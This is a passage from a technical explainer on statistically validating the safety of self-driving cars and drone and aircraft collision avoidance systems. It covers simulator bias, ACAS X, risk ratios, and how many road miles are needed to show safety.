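The method needs fewer runs than crude simulation when engineers want a bound very close to the true value. If the true failure probability is one in a million, getting a bound within 10% of it takes about 270 million crude runs. With α = 0.15 and a nearly perfect dangerous distribution, the method takes about 100 million.

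Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on much more common failures. For a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the failure probability was about 0.0137. A million runs with α = 0.15 gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for crude Monte Carlo, both at 99.9999% confidence. Their map of the dangerous region missed some failures, but the natural runs covered those. In a braking test with two cars, where the failure probability was 0.00845, their bound also approached the true value faster than the crude Monte Carlo bound.

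## What a simulated crash rate says about the road

A good sampler can estimate a car's crash rate in a simulator to within a few per cent, but the rate on the road may be very different. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts. If s and r are the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, and ŝ and r̂ are the estimates, then

ŝ − r̂ = (ŝ − s) + (s − r) + (r − r̂)

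More simulation runs reduce the sampling error ŝ − s in the simulated crash rate, and more driving reduces the sampling error r − r̂ in the crash rate measured on the road. Only a better simulator reduces the bias s − r, the difference between the simulator's true crash rate and the road's.

### Checking a simulator against road data

Zhao and colleagues propose a check that starts with an agreed tolerance and confidence level. In their worked example, a "failure" is a near miss, and the failure rates on the road and in simulation must agree to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%).

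The difference of 1.15 points is within the tolerance, but its standard error is large:

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 points

A bell curve centred on a difference of 1.15 points, with this standard error, has 83% of its area within two points of zero. This is less than the required 95%, so the simulator fails the test. Its bias may still be within two points, but the data don't rule out a larger one.

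Running more simulations barely helps, because the 500 road scenarios contribute 86% of the variance. In the example, doubling the simulated runs to 4,000 raises the figure to 91%, but mainly because the simulated near-miss rate happens to rise from 2.25% to 2.55%. If the rate had not changed, the figure would have been 84%. The engineers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs, and narrowly pass.

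The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the simulator's rate. If they know only that the simulator's rate is within two percentage points of the road rate, the road rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval from 1.8% to 5.0%, so with such a loose bound on the bias, the 50,000 simulations add almost no information about the road rate.

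### When the road sample contains no failures

Serious crashes are much rarer than near misses. Suppose the car crashes in one road scenario in 10,000 but in only one simulated scenario in a million. A sample of 500 road scenarios has a 95% chance of containing no crash, and a sample of 2,000 simulated ones has a 99.8% chance. If neither sample contains a crash, both estimated crash rates and their standard errors are zero, so the simulator passes at any tolerance even though its true crash rate is 100 times too low.

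Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They treat a failed check as a useful warning, but they don't take a pass as proof that the simulator is accurate. To establish its accuracy, engineers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and about how carefully its developers built it. Zhao and colleagues leave a method for combining this evidence with test results to future work.

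A confidence bound at least shows the uncertainty. After 500 road scenarios without a crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the crash rate, which is 6,000 times the simulated rate in this example.

Near misses are common enough to count, but they can reliably stand in for crashes only if the simulator also reproduces how often a near miss becomes a crash. Even if the rates match, the simulated failures may differ from the real ones. The check also gives equal weight to errors in both directions, although Zhao and colleagues point out that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a hazard the simulator misses could be catastrophic.

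### Simulated sensors

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these two errors false alarms and false confidence. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most therefore can't show whether, for example, more realistic images make test results more accurate.

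Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors using a small model car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of the car and tracks. They tested an end-to-end system, in which one network turns camera images into driving commands, and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar.

| Test | Failures on the real track | Failures in simulation |
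|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Modular system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In total, the car failed 7 of 16 real runs and 5 of 16 simulated runs. The totals are similar, but every simulated failure came from a test that the real car always passed.

To find out why the modular system failed, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation, so perception errors had caused the failures. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate, with a turning radius 45% too small on left turns, but this caused no failures in this test.

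The team also inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data while it drove, and the number of failures then matched the number on the real track in all three tests. The samples are small, and a model car in a quiet room avoids most of the difficulties of a street. But the results show that the simulator's bias can change direction from one test to the next, so no single correction factor would have fixed it.

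Newer simulators rebuild scenes from real recordings. In three runs per setting, *Cam2Sim* (2026) found that this brought a car's path closer to the real one than standard simulator graphics did. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests a world model, a neural network that generates the camera images a car would see as it drives. A planner made the same decision to go or stop on real camera frames and their simulated versions 99.0% of the time, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 m. This is close agreement for ordinary driving, but a crash rate could depend on the 1% of cases where the decisions differed.

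*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the company's own paper, presents a world model that can generate rare events such as a horse in a city street, rocks falling onto a mountain road and a rear-end collision. On a benchmark of driving videos, the model had the highest average score of seven models for qualities such as smooth motion and consistent backgrounds. Realistic video of a collision doesn't show that collisions happen as often in the model as on the road. The model also had much less training data for crashes, with 5.4 million driving samples but only 12,000 from a category of public video that includes collisions.

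### Simulated road users

Researchers often measure the realism of simulated traffic with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As *ECoSim* (2026) describes it, a simulator takes the start of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the 32 versions make the recorded future, based on features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions.

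SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653 out of 1 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.68 for simulated drivers that learned by driving among copies of themselves, and 0.725 after adding a little human data. SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, scored highest at 0.755 despite a worse collision rate. These scores come from a challenge whose scoring has changed over the years, so small differences between papers may not mean much.

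A high score is weak evidence that a simulator gets crash rates right. Whether road users collide made up 25% of the score in the 2025 edition, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). Recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no collisions, so a simulator in which nobody ever collides would do best on this part while badly underestimating the crash rate. The 32 versions are also too few to test rare behaviour. If a driver has a one in 1,000 chance of running a red light, there is a 97% chance that none of the 32 includes it.

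*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) compares simulated behaviour across whole scenes with real data. It also reports how often simulated road users collide, leave the road or run red lights. These rates are more useful for safety claims because engineers can compare them with real-world rates.

Simulated crashes can be unrealistic even when the simulated crash rate is right. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. In the real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard in the last few seconds. In crashes from two earlier generators, the other driver mostly kept accelerating towards the tested car. A car tested against such drivers is hit harder, and is in some collisions that a real driver would have prevented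 by braking.

Peng and colleagues' own generator, CrashSim, uses patterns from real crashes to reproduce the braking. It also matched the real mix of crash types more closely than the earlier generators. Part of that match is built in, because CrashSim uses crash-type statistics to choose which conflicts to generate. Those statistics come from human driving, and a self-driving car may have a different mix of crashes.

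### Reactions to the tested car

The simplest simulated traffic replays recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it, which is a false alarm. Simulations with drivers who react can miss crashes if those drivers are too accommodating. For example, if the car turns left into too small a gap, and oncoming drivers brake in time in 90% of cases in the simulator but only 70% on the road, the real crash rate for these turns is three times the simulated one.

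*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared results from fixed and reactive traffic in the nuPlan simulator. At intersections, how often the car came within one second of a collision had a correlation of only about 0.43 between the two kinds of traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines an even simpler test, which measures the distance between a planned path and the recorded one without letting the car drive. Across seven planners, this distance had no correlation with driving scores in a reactive simulator.

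### Correcting a simulated average with paired drives

Sim2Val's main purpose is to combine road and simulation data without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Engineers drive n real scenarios and simulate the same ones, then simulate k more. For each scenario, F is the real result and G the simulated one:

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G over the extra simulations

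With β = 1, this is the simulated average plus the average difference between road and simulator in the pairs, so it corrects for the simulator's bias. The best β depends on how closely the two sets of results are related. If ρ is their correlation, the variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

Luo and colleagues tried this on 138 real drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations. The simulated and real values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Reaching the same precision with road data alone would have taken 807 drives. For a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07, the method barely improved precision.

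The benefit is likely to be much smaller for crashes. Suppose the simulator reproduces half of the real crashes and adds an equal number of false ones. The correlation is then about 0.5, so even unlimited simulation would cut the variance by only 25%. Three million road miles with simulation would give the same precision as four million without it. If the paired drives contain no crashes, engineers can't estimate the correlation. Luo and colleagues present the method as a way to estimate averages, not rare extremes. The method also assumes that the drives are a fair sample of real use, although test data often favours interesting or dangerous situations.

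### From scenario results to a rate

A list of scenario results becomes a failure rate only when engineers weight each class of scenario by how often it occurs:

failure rate = Σ (share of class i × failure probability in class i)

Here are made-up figures for left turns:

| Class of left turn | Share of turns | Failure probability | Contribution to rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, no pedestrians | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000095 |
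| Busy crossing | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000049 |
| Pedestrian hidden behind a van | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 0.00005 |
| All left turns | 100% | | 0.00011 |

An unweighted average of the three failure probabilities would be 1.7%, almost 160 times the true rate. The shares matter as much as the test results, since the overall failure rate would nearly double if the hidden pedestrian appeared in 0.3% of turns instead of 0.1%. Within each class, engineers also have to draw scenarios in the proportions found on the road or correct for the difference with weights, as in importance sampling.

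The shares come from the operational profile, which engineers estimate from driving data. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of doing this, such as counting how many times per hour each class of scenario appears in recordings. One such dataset covers 6,000 km of public roads. If a class never appears in those 6,000 km, then by the 3/n rule it could still happen as often as once every 2,000 km.

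Engineers also need the distribution of speeds, distances and timings within each class. Methods that estimate it without assuming a particular shape need far more data as the number of quantities grows, so researchers often assume the quantities are independent. If it rains during 10% of turns and is dark during 30%, assuming independence gives 3% for turns in both rain and darkness. The real share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. De Gelder and colleagues note that work on scenario frequencies has rarely discussed this uncertainty. Bootstrapping can measure it by repeating the estimate on many random resamples of the recordings.

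### When scenario tests beat random miles

Developers also use tests to find and fix faults. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to compare scenario tests with random miles, which they treat as a series of scenarios drawn from the operational profile. They assume that the car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario, and that finding the fault leads to a perfect repair. After t random scenarios, the expected failure probability is

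q(1 − q)ᵗ

If the fault could appear equally in every class of scenario, scenario tests reduce risk more than random scenarios do only if each test is more likely to trigger the fault. If the fault exists in only one of n classes and every class gets the same number of tests, scenario tests do better when that class makes up less than 1/n of real driving. This second result assumes that a test in that class is no more likely to trigger the fault than a natural scenario from it.

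For example, take a fault with q = 1 in 100,000, a budget of 10,000 tests and 100 classes:

| Share of real driving in the faulty class | Chance that random miles find the fault | Chance that scenario tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Scenario tests are therefore better at finding faults in unusual situations, while random miles are better when the fault is in a common situation and the scenario tests are spread over many others.

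The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure, on average, only once every 5,000 years. Fixing many such faults could reduce risk less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

### The worst rate within a set distance

If engineers aren't sure of the operational profile, they can calculate the worst failure rate over a whole range of possible profiles. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, consider every distribution within a distance δ of the assumed one:

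worst rate = highest P(failure) over all distributions P with W(P, P₀) ≤ δ

P₀ is the assumed distribution, and W is a version of the Wasserstein distance that weights the probability moved by the square of the distance it moves. The worst distribution is therefore P₀ with the cases closest to failure moved into the failure region, as many as the limit δ allows. The worst rate is the probability, under P₀, of the failure region enlarged to include these cases.

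Suppose again that x follows a standard bell curve and the car fails when x is above 5, which has a probability of 0.00000029:

| δ, in standard deviations | Enlarged region starts at | Worst failure probability | Multiple of the assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.40 | 0.0000053 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 3.74 | 0.000092 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 0.0027 | 9,300 |

Ahn and colleagues prove that when failures lie r standard deviations from the centre, the worst-case failure rate is at least about δ²/r² for large r. The rate under the assumed bell curve falls much faster as r grows. For very rare failures, the worst-case rate therefore depends mostly on δ, which the paper takes as given.

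Choosing δ is difficult because very different errors can have the same distance. Shifting the whole bell curve by 0.1 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.1 but raises the failure probability only 1.7-fold. The worst distribution at that distance puts 0.27% of cases in the failure region. If x is something engineers can measure on the road, such as how much faster an oncoming car is than predicted, they could rule out this worst distribution with about 1,100 independent measurements, all below 5.

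A small δ takes a lot of data to justify. Engineers would need about 3.8 million measurements to estimate the mean of x to within 0.001 standard deviations with 95% confidence, and the rest of the distribution could still be wrong. By the 3/n rule, about 570,000 measurements, all below 5, would directly establish the bound of 0.0000053 that δ = 0.001 gives.

The method also requires a convex failure region, meaning that any point between two failures is also a failure. A car that fails only when x is above 5 or below −4 doesn't qualify. Even when the region is convex, the method accounts only for errors in how often situations occur, not for errors in how the simulated car responds to them. If the simulated car detects a pedestrian whom the real sensors would miss, that case stays outside the failure region unless the enlargement happens to include it.

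Engineers can still use the calculation to see how sensitive a claim is to error in the assumed distribution. In the table, a claim that the failure probability is below one in 100,000 holds at δ = 0.001 but not at δ = 0.01. To defend it, they would have to show that the assumed distribution is accurate to within δ = 0.001.

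## Collision avoidance for drones and aircraft

Aviation standards already use a probability estimated in simulation as a pass mark for collision avoidance systems. This is possible partly because an encounter between two aircraft is much simpler than street traffic. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that most encounters involve only one other aircraft, and simulations can treat each aircraft as a point. Developers also have months of radar recordings of aircraft moving near one another.

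Flight planning and air traffic control keep most aircraft apart. A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection and acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. Since the 1990s, large aircraft have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It projects both aircraft forward at their present velocities, simulates a climb and a descent that each begin after a five-second pilot delay, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation.

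TCAS adds many hand-written rules to this calculation. They are hard to change without side effects, and in busy airspace they produce many unnecessary alerts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore supported a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which replaces most of the rules with a table computed in advance. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

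### How ACAS X computes its table

ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, has these parts:

| Part | In ACAS Xa |
|---|---|
| State | Difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally |
| Actions | Advisories such as "do not climb", or no advisory |
| Transition probabilities | Random accelerations by the other aircraft and a random delay before the pilot responds |
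| Costs | A large cost for a collision, and small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory |

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 16 possible advisories. The developers divide the states into a grid and use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state s and advisory a, they calculate

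cost(s, a) = cost of issuing a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest cost of any action in s′)

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory to climb or descend carries a penalty of 10. One step before the aircraft meet, the probability of a collision is 5% if the aircraft climbs, 40% if it descends and 30% if it does nothing. The expected penalties are 510 for climbing, 4,010 for descending and 3,000 for doing nothing. The lowest, 510, becomes the value of this state when the calculation moves back another step.

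In some states close to a collision, the table gives no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would help and an alert carries a penalty. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, the table also delays an advisory until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

The calculation is practical only because a few numbers describe the encounter. The time until the aircraft are too close replaces five horizontal quantities: distance, bearing, relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. With 30 grid values for each quantity, using all five instead would make the table 30⁴, or 810,000, times larger.

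ACAS Xu, for larger uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small drones, advise gentler climbs and descents because these aircraft often can't climb quickly. To compensate, both systems can also advise turns. They do this using a second table, whose state describes horizontal positions and speeds in detail but reduces the vertical ones to a single time value.

### Looking up an advisory in flight

The aircraft's sensors don't give the exact state, so ACAS X represents its belief as a set of weighted samples. It looks up the costs for each sample, averages them using the weights, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. Here is a made-up belief with three samples:

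| Other aircraft's relative altitude | Weight | Climb | Descend | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ft above | 0.6 | 900 | 12 | 10 |
| 50 ft above | 0.3 | 600 | 200 | 700 |
| 100 ft below | 0.1 | 60 | 700 | 400 |
| Weighted average | | 726 | 137 | 256 |

A system that used only the most likely sample would issue no advisory. Averaging over all three gives a descent.

This is the QMDP shortcut, which assigns no value to gathering information. That probably matters less here than at the junction, because position reports keep arriving whichever advisory the pilot follows.

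When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X looks up the result of each advisory for each aircraft separately, then chooses the advisory whose worst result is least bad. It therefore doesn't need a table for every combination of aircraft.

### Encounters sampled from radar records

To test the table, developers need realistic encounters. Katz and colleagues describe models fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Each model usually has two Bayesian networks, which represent how quantities depend on one another (for example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster). The first network supplies the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft. Repeated draws from the second supply how their motion changes from one moment to the next, producing two complete flight paths.

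For aircraft under air traffic control, the model generates both paths together, because a controller's instructions to one pilot often depend on where the other aircraft is. For aircraft whose pilots avoid each other by sight, it samples the two paths separately and then combines them into an encounter.

The simulator runs each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system and counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that the chance of such an event being an actual collision is below 10%. When near mid-air collisions are very rare, developers use importance sampling to generate more of them.

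The random accelerations used to compute the table are simpler than the movements in the encounter model, so the simulations test ACAS X on traffic it wasn't directly optimised for. But the developers spent 15 months repeatedly testing the logic in simulation and changing it. Unless they test the chosen settings on new encounters, those settings may look better than they are, just as a planner's chosen plan may have scored best partly by luck.

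### The risk ratio

The usual measure of success is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

The risk ratio is the risk of a collision with the system divided by the risk without it, so a ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference. Earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues found that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (a ratio of 0.016) if both have it and follow its advisories. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that ACAS X had a 17% to 54% lower probability of a near mid-air collision than TCAS on large sets of simulated encounters.

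The encounter counts for a worked example come from ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), an FAA-funded university study that is still awaiting the agency's review. It describes a set of 10,000 encounters from an MIT Lincoln Laboratory model, in which 2,709 end in a near miss if nobody manoeuvres. Suppose a drone's avoidance system gives these results on the same encounters:

| | Near miss with the system | No near miss with the system | Total |
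|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss without the system | 700 | 2,009 | 2,709 |
| No near miss without the system | 50 | 7,241 | 7,291 |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |

The risk ratio R is 750/2,709, or 0.277. In 50 encounters, the system caused a near miss that would not otherwise have happened, for example by turning the drone towards an aircraft that would have passed safely. Because both sets of runs use the same encounters, the standard error is approximately

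√(700(1 − R)² + 2,009R² + 50) / 2,709 ≈ 0.0088

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated ratio, from 0.260 to 0.294, so a system required to stay below 0.30 would pass. With only 32 initial near misses, nine of which the system failed to prevent, the ratio would be almost the same, but the interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.45.

### Limits for small drones

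According to ASSURE, the drone standard from the standards body ASTM limits the risk ratio to 0.30 for near mid-air collisions and 0.50 for loss of well clear, which means entering a wider boundary (2,000 ft horizontally). Both limits apply to encounters with crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The drone has to keep clear by itself because the other pilot may never see it.

To judge whether these limits are strict enough, ASSURE estimated how well two human pilots avoid each other by sight. In staged flights, pilots spotted the other aircraft in 55 of 60 overtakes of a light aeroplane, 33 of 79 encounters with a helicopter, and 22 of 50 overtakes of a drone with an 18 ft wingspan. The researchers fitted a model of visual detection to the results for crewed aircraft, together with earlier tests, and used it in simulated encounters. These are the near-miss risk ratios for two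 Cessna 172s:

| Delay between seeing and turning | One pilot avoids | Both avoid | Both avoid, turning three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.247 |
| 6 seconds | 0.678 | 0.444 | 0.297 |
| 9 seconds | 0.781 | 0.500 | 0.359 |
| 12 seconds | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.466 |

ASSURE cites the 0.297 figure to support the 0.30 limit. It deliberately chose a demanding comparison. Its standard case, with a 12-second delay and an ordinary turn, gives 0.584 when both pilots try to avoid each other, so a drone that just meets the limit does about twice as well in this model as two ordinary pilots.

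These figures appear to come from a much smaller sample than the 10,000 encounters the report states. Every near-miss ratio in the table is a multiple of 1/320, which fits a smaller set that ASSURE also used, in which 32 of 100 encounters end in a near miss and each encounter is run ten times. The stated total of 224,000 simulated encounters also fits the smaller set, since 10,000 encounters would have given 22.4 million. If all 320 runs were independent, the 95% interval around 0.297 would be about 0.25 to 0.35, but the ten runs of each encounter share the same starting paths, so the real interval is probably wider.

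MIT Lincoln Laboratory's estimates for human pilots are much lower. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) puts their near-miss ratio between 0.004 and 0.24, below the drone limit of 0.30. However, a near miss with a drone is less likely to be a collision because a drone is small. The paper multiplies the ratio by the probability that a near miss is a collision, and gets at most 0.0003 for a drone that meets the limit and 0.0001 to 0.006 for two crewed aircraft. It concludes that the limit is at least as safe as current practice, which is true for most of that range but not for the most effective pairs of pilots.

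The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), covers drones up to 25 ft across that fly below 100 knots. It assumes they encounter light crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. In July 2025, ASTM began revising the standard and will reconsider the risk ratios in light of both studies. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) is also meant to include guidance on complying with new probabilistic definitions of loss of well clear and of the event that stands in for a collision.

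### What the ratio cancels

If a model generates twice as many encounters of every kind as really occur, the near misses with and without the system both double, and the risk ratio stays the same. Developers can therefore estimate the ratio without knowing how often a drone meets other aircraft. To turn it into a crash rate, they need that frequency after all:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × P(near miss without the system) × risk ratio × P(collision given a near miss)

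Each encounter carries a 0.8% risk of collision if we take the 27% near-miss rate from the 10,000-encounter set, a risk ratio of 0.30, and a 10% chance that a near miss is a collision. Katz and colleagues give the mid-air collision rate for general aviation in the United States as about one in 4 million flight hours. To match that rate, the drone could have at most one encounter in about 32,000 flight hours. If only 1% of near misses were collisions, it could have ten times as many encounters. Moving the drone to busier airspace would raise its collision rate without changing its risk ratio.

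Errors in the assumed mix of encounters don't cancel out of the ratio. If a system has a ratio of 0.1 against aircraft that fly straight and 0.7 against aircraft that turn, its overall ratio is 0.22 when straight flight accounts for 80% of the near misses without the system, but 0.40 if the true share is 50%. The number of harmless encounters also affects the ratio, because the system can cause near misses in them. In the worked example, ten times as many harmless encounters for each dangerous one would raise the near misses caused by the system from 50 to 500, and the ratio from 0.28 to 0.44.

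Errors in how pilots respond affect only the runs with the system, so they don't cancel either. Suppose that in 10% of encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, one pilot ignores the advisory, so the aircraft have only the protection of a single system. TCAS then reduces the risk by a factor of 37 instead of 62. A pilot can do even worse by acting against an advisory. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

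Sensor noise also appears only in the runs with the system. Wu and Lee (2020), at NASA, simulated many encounters between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found that sensor uncertainty made the safety results considerably worse.

MGHPCC's project summary *ACAS X* reports billions of simulated flight hours, but only real flight data can show whether the simulated pilots and sensors are realistic. During the development of ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check and update the simulations. Aviation also has an advantage after deployment, because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every instruction to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these broadcasts to look for problems.

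Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended but did not prevent the collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. They see the accident as a reason to develop ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters.

### Why low-altitude drone flight is harder

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Amazon Prime Air. When an aircraft doesn't broadcast its position, the company's drones can reliably detect it only within a kilometre, which leaves seconds to decide. The avoidance manoeuvre itself takes several seconds, and the drone can move only a few tens of metres from its route before it risks meeting obstacles or other drones. Police helicopters and paramotors also turn more often than aircraft at cruising altitude, so it is less accurate to assume that they will fly straight.

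Cameras measure an aircraft's direction well but its distance poorly. Suppose a drone and another aircraft are both flying level, and the drone predicts that the aircraft will pass 40 m to its right and 10 m above it. If the distance estimate is wrong, the aircraft could actually pass 40 m to the left. Steering directly away from the predicted point would then take the drone mostly left, towards the aircraft's real path.

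Callari and colleagues compare that policy with one that steers the drone away from the plane containing both aircraft's directions of travel, because most of the error lies near that plane. In this example the plane is horizontal, so the drone descends, which is the right move whichever side the other aircraft passes on. The second policy had a substantially lower risk ratio in their simulations with crewed aircraft. These simulations limit the drone to one pre-programmed manoeuvre, with no corrections during it.

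The definition of a near miss also fits small drones badly. A drone that can move 40 m sideways often can't get outside a 500 ft (152 m) boundary, even if it easily avoids the collision. In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues propose deriving a smaller near-miss volume from the risk of collision when neither aircraft manoeuvres. Risk ratios that use different volumes aren't directly comparable, because the same sideways move might prevent a near miss under one definition but not under the other.

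Recorded traffic is also less useful near the ground. Underhill and Weinert (2021) write in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* that the earlier MIT Lincoln Laboratory models were not sufficient for assessing small drones below 500 ft. Newer models separate helicopters from single-engine and multi-engine aeroplanes. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concludes that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment of the risk ratio.

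New rules could change how pilots behave around drones. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* describes a US proposal under which crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Encounter models built from older recordings don't include pilots yielding to drones. ASSURE's pilots failed to spot the drone in more than half of their overtakes.

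Data is scarcest for encounters between two drones. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) studied what such encounters might look like, but left estimating their frequency to future work, when drone flights would be more routine. ASTM's 2025 standard defines a way to measure how well a system reduces the risk of drone-to-drone collisions, but does not yet set a limit.

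## What driven miles can prove

Miles driven on public roads have no simulator bias, because the pedestrians, sensor faults and other drivers are real. But death rates estimated from those miles have a large sampling error. Deaths are so rare that even a big fleet may not drive far enough to show whether it causes fewer of them than human drivers do.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

The best-known estimate of the distance required comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They start from US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound then gives the distance n that a self-driving fleet has to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

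n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, which happen 77 times per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies, and they support only a claim of parity with human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose the fleet's true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. After n miles, the estimated rate has a standard error of √(λ/n), and its upper bound has to be below H:

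λ + 1.645√(λ/n) < H, so n > λ × (1.645/(H − λ))² ≈ 5 billion miles

The fleet would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, but it would have only a 50% chance of passing the test, because bad luck could easily push the count above 43. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement is 5% instead of 20%. Large improvements are far easier to detect. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would need about 580 million miles for the same chance of passing.

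Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, gives a more recent figure for the areas where Waymo operates. It counts 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This figure isn't directly comparable with 1.09, because it counts vehicles instead of deaths, so a collision between two cars that kills one person counts twice. But it is a better benchmark for a fleet that counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes, and it lowers the minimum for parity to about 136 million miles.

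### Starting from a partial belief

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which spreads probability over all possible death rates. With few or no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and nobody can justify the shape in detail.

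Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference as a way round this. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that is consistent with it. In their example, the assessor believes two things:

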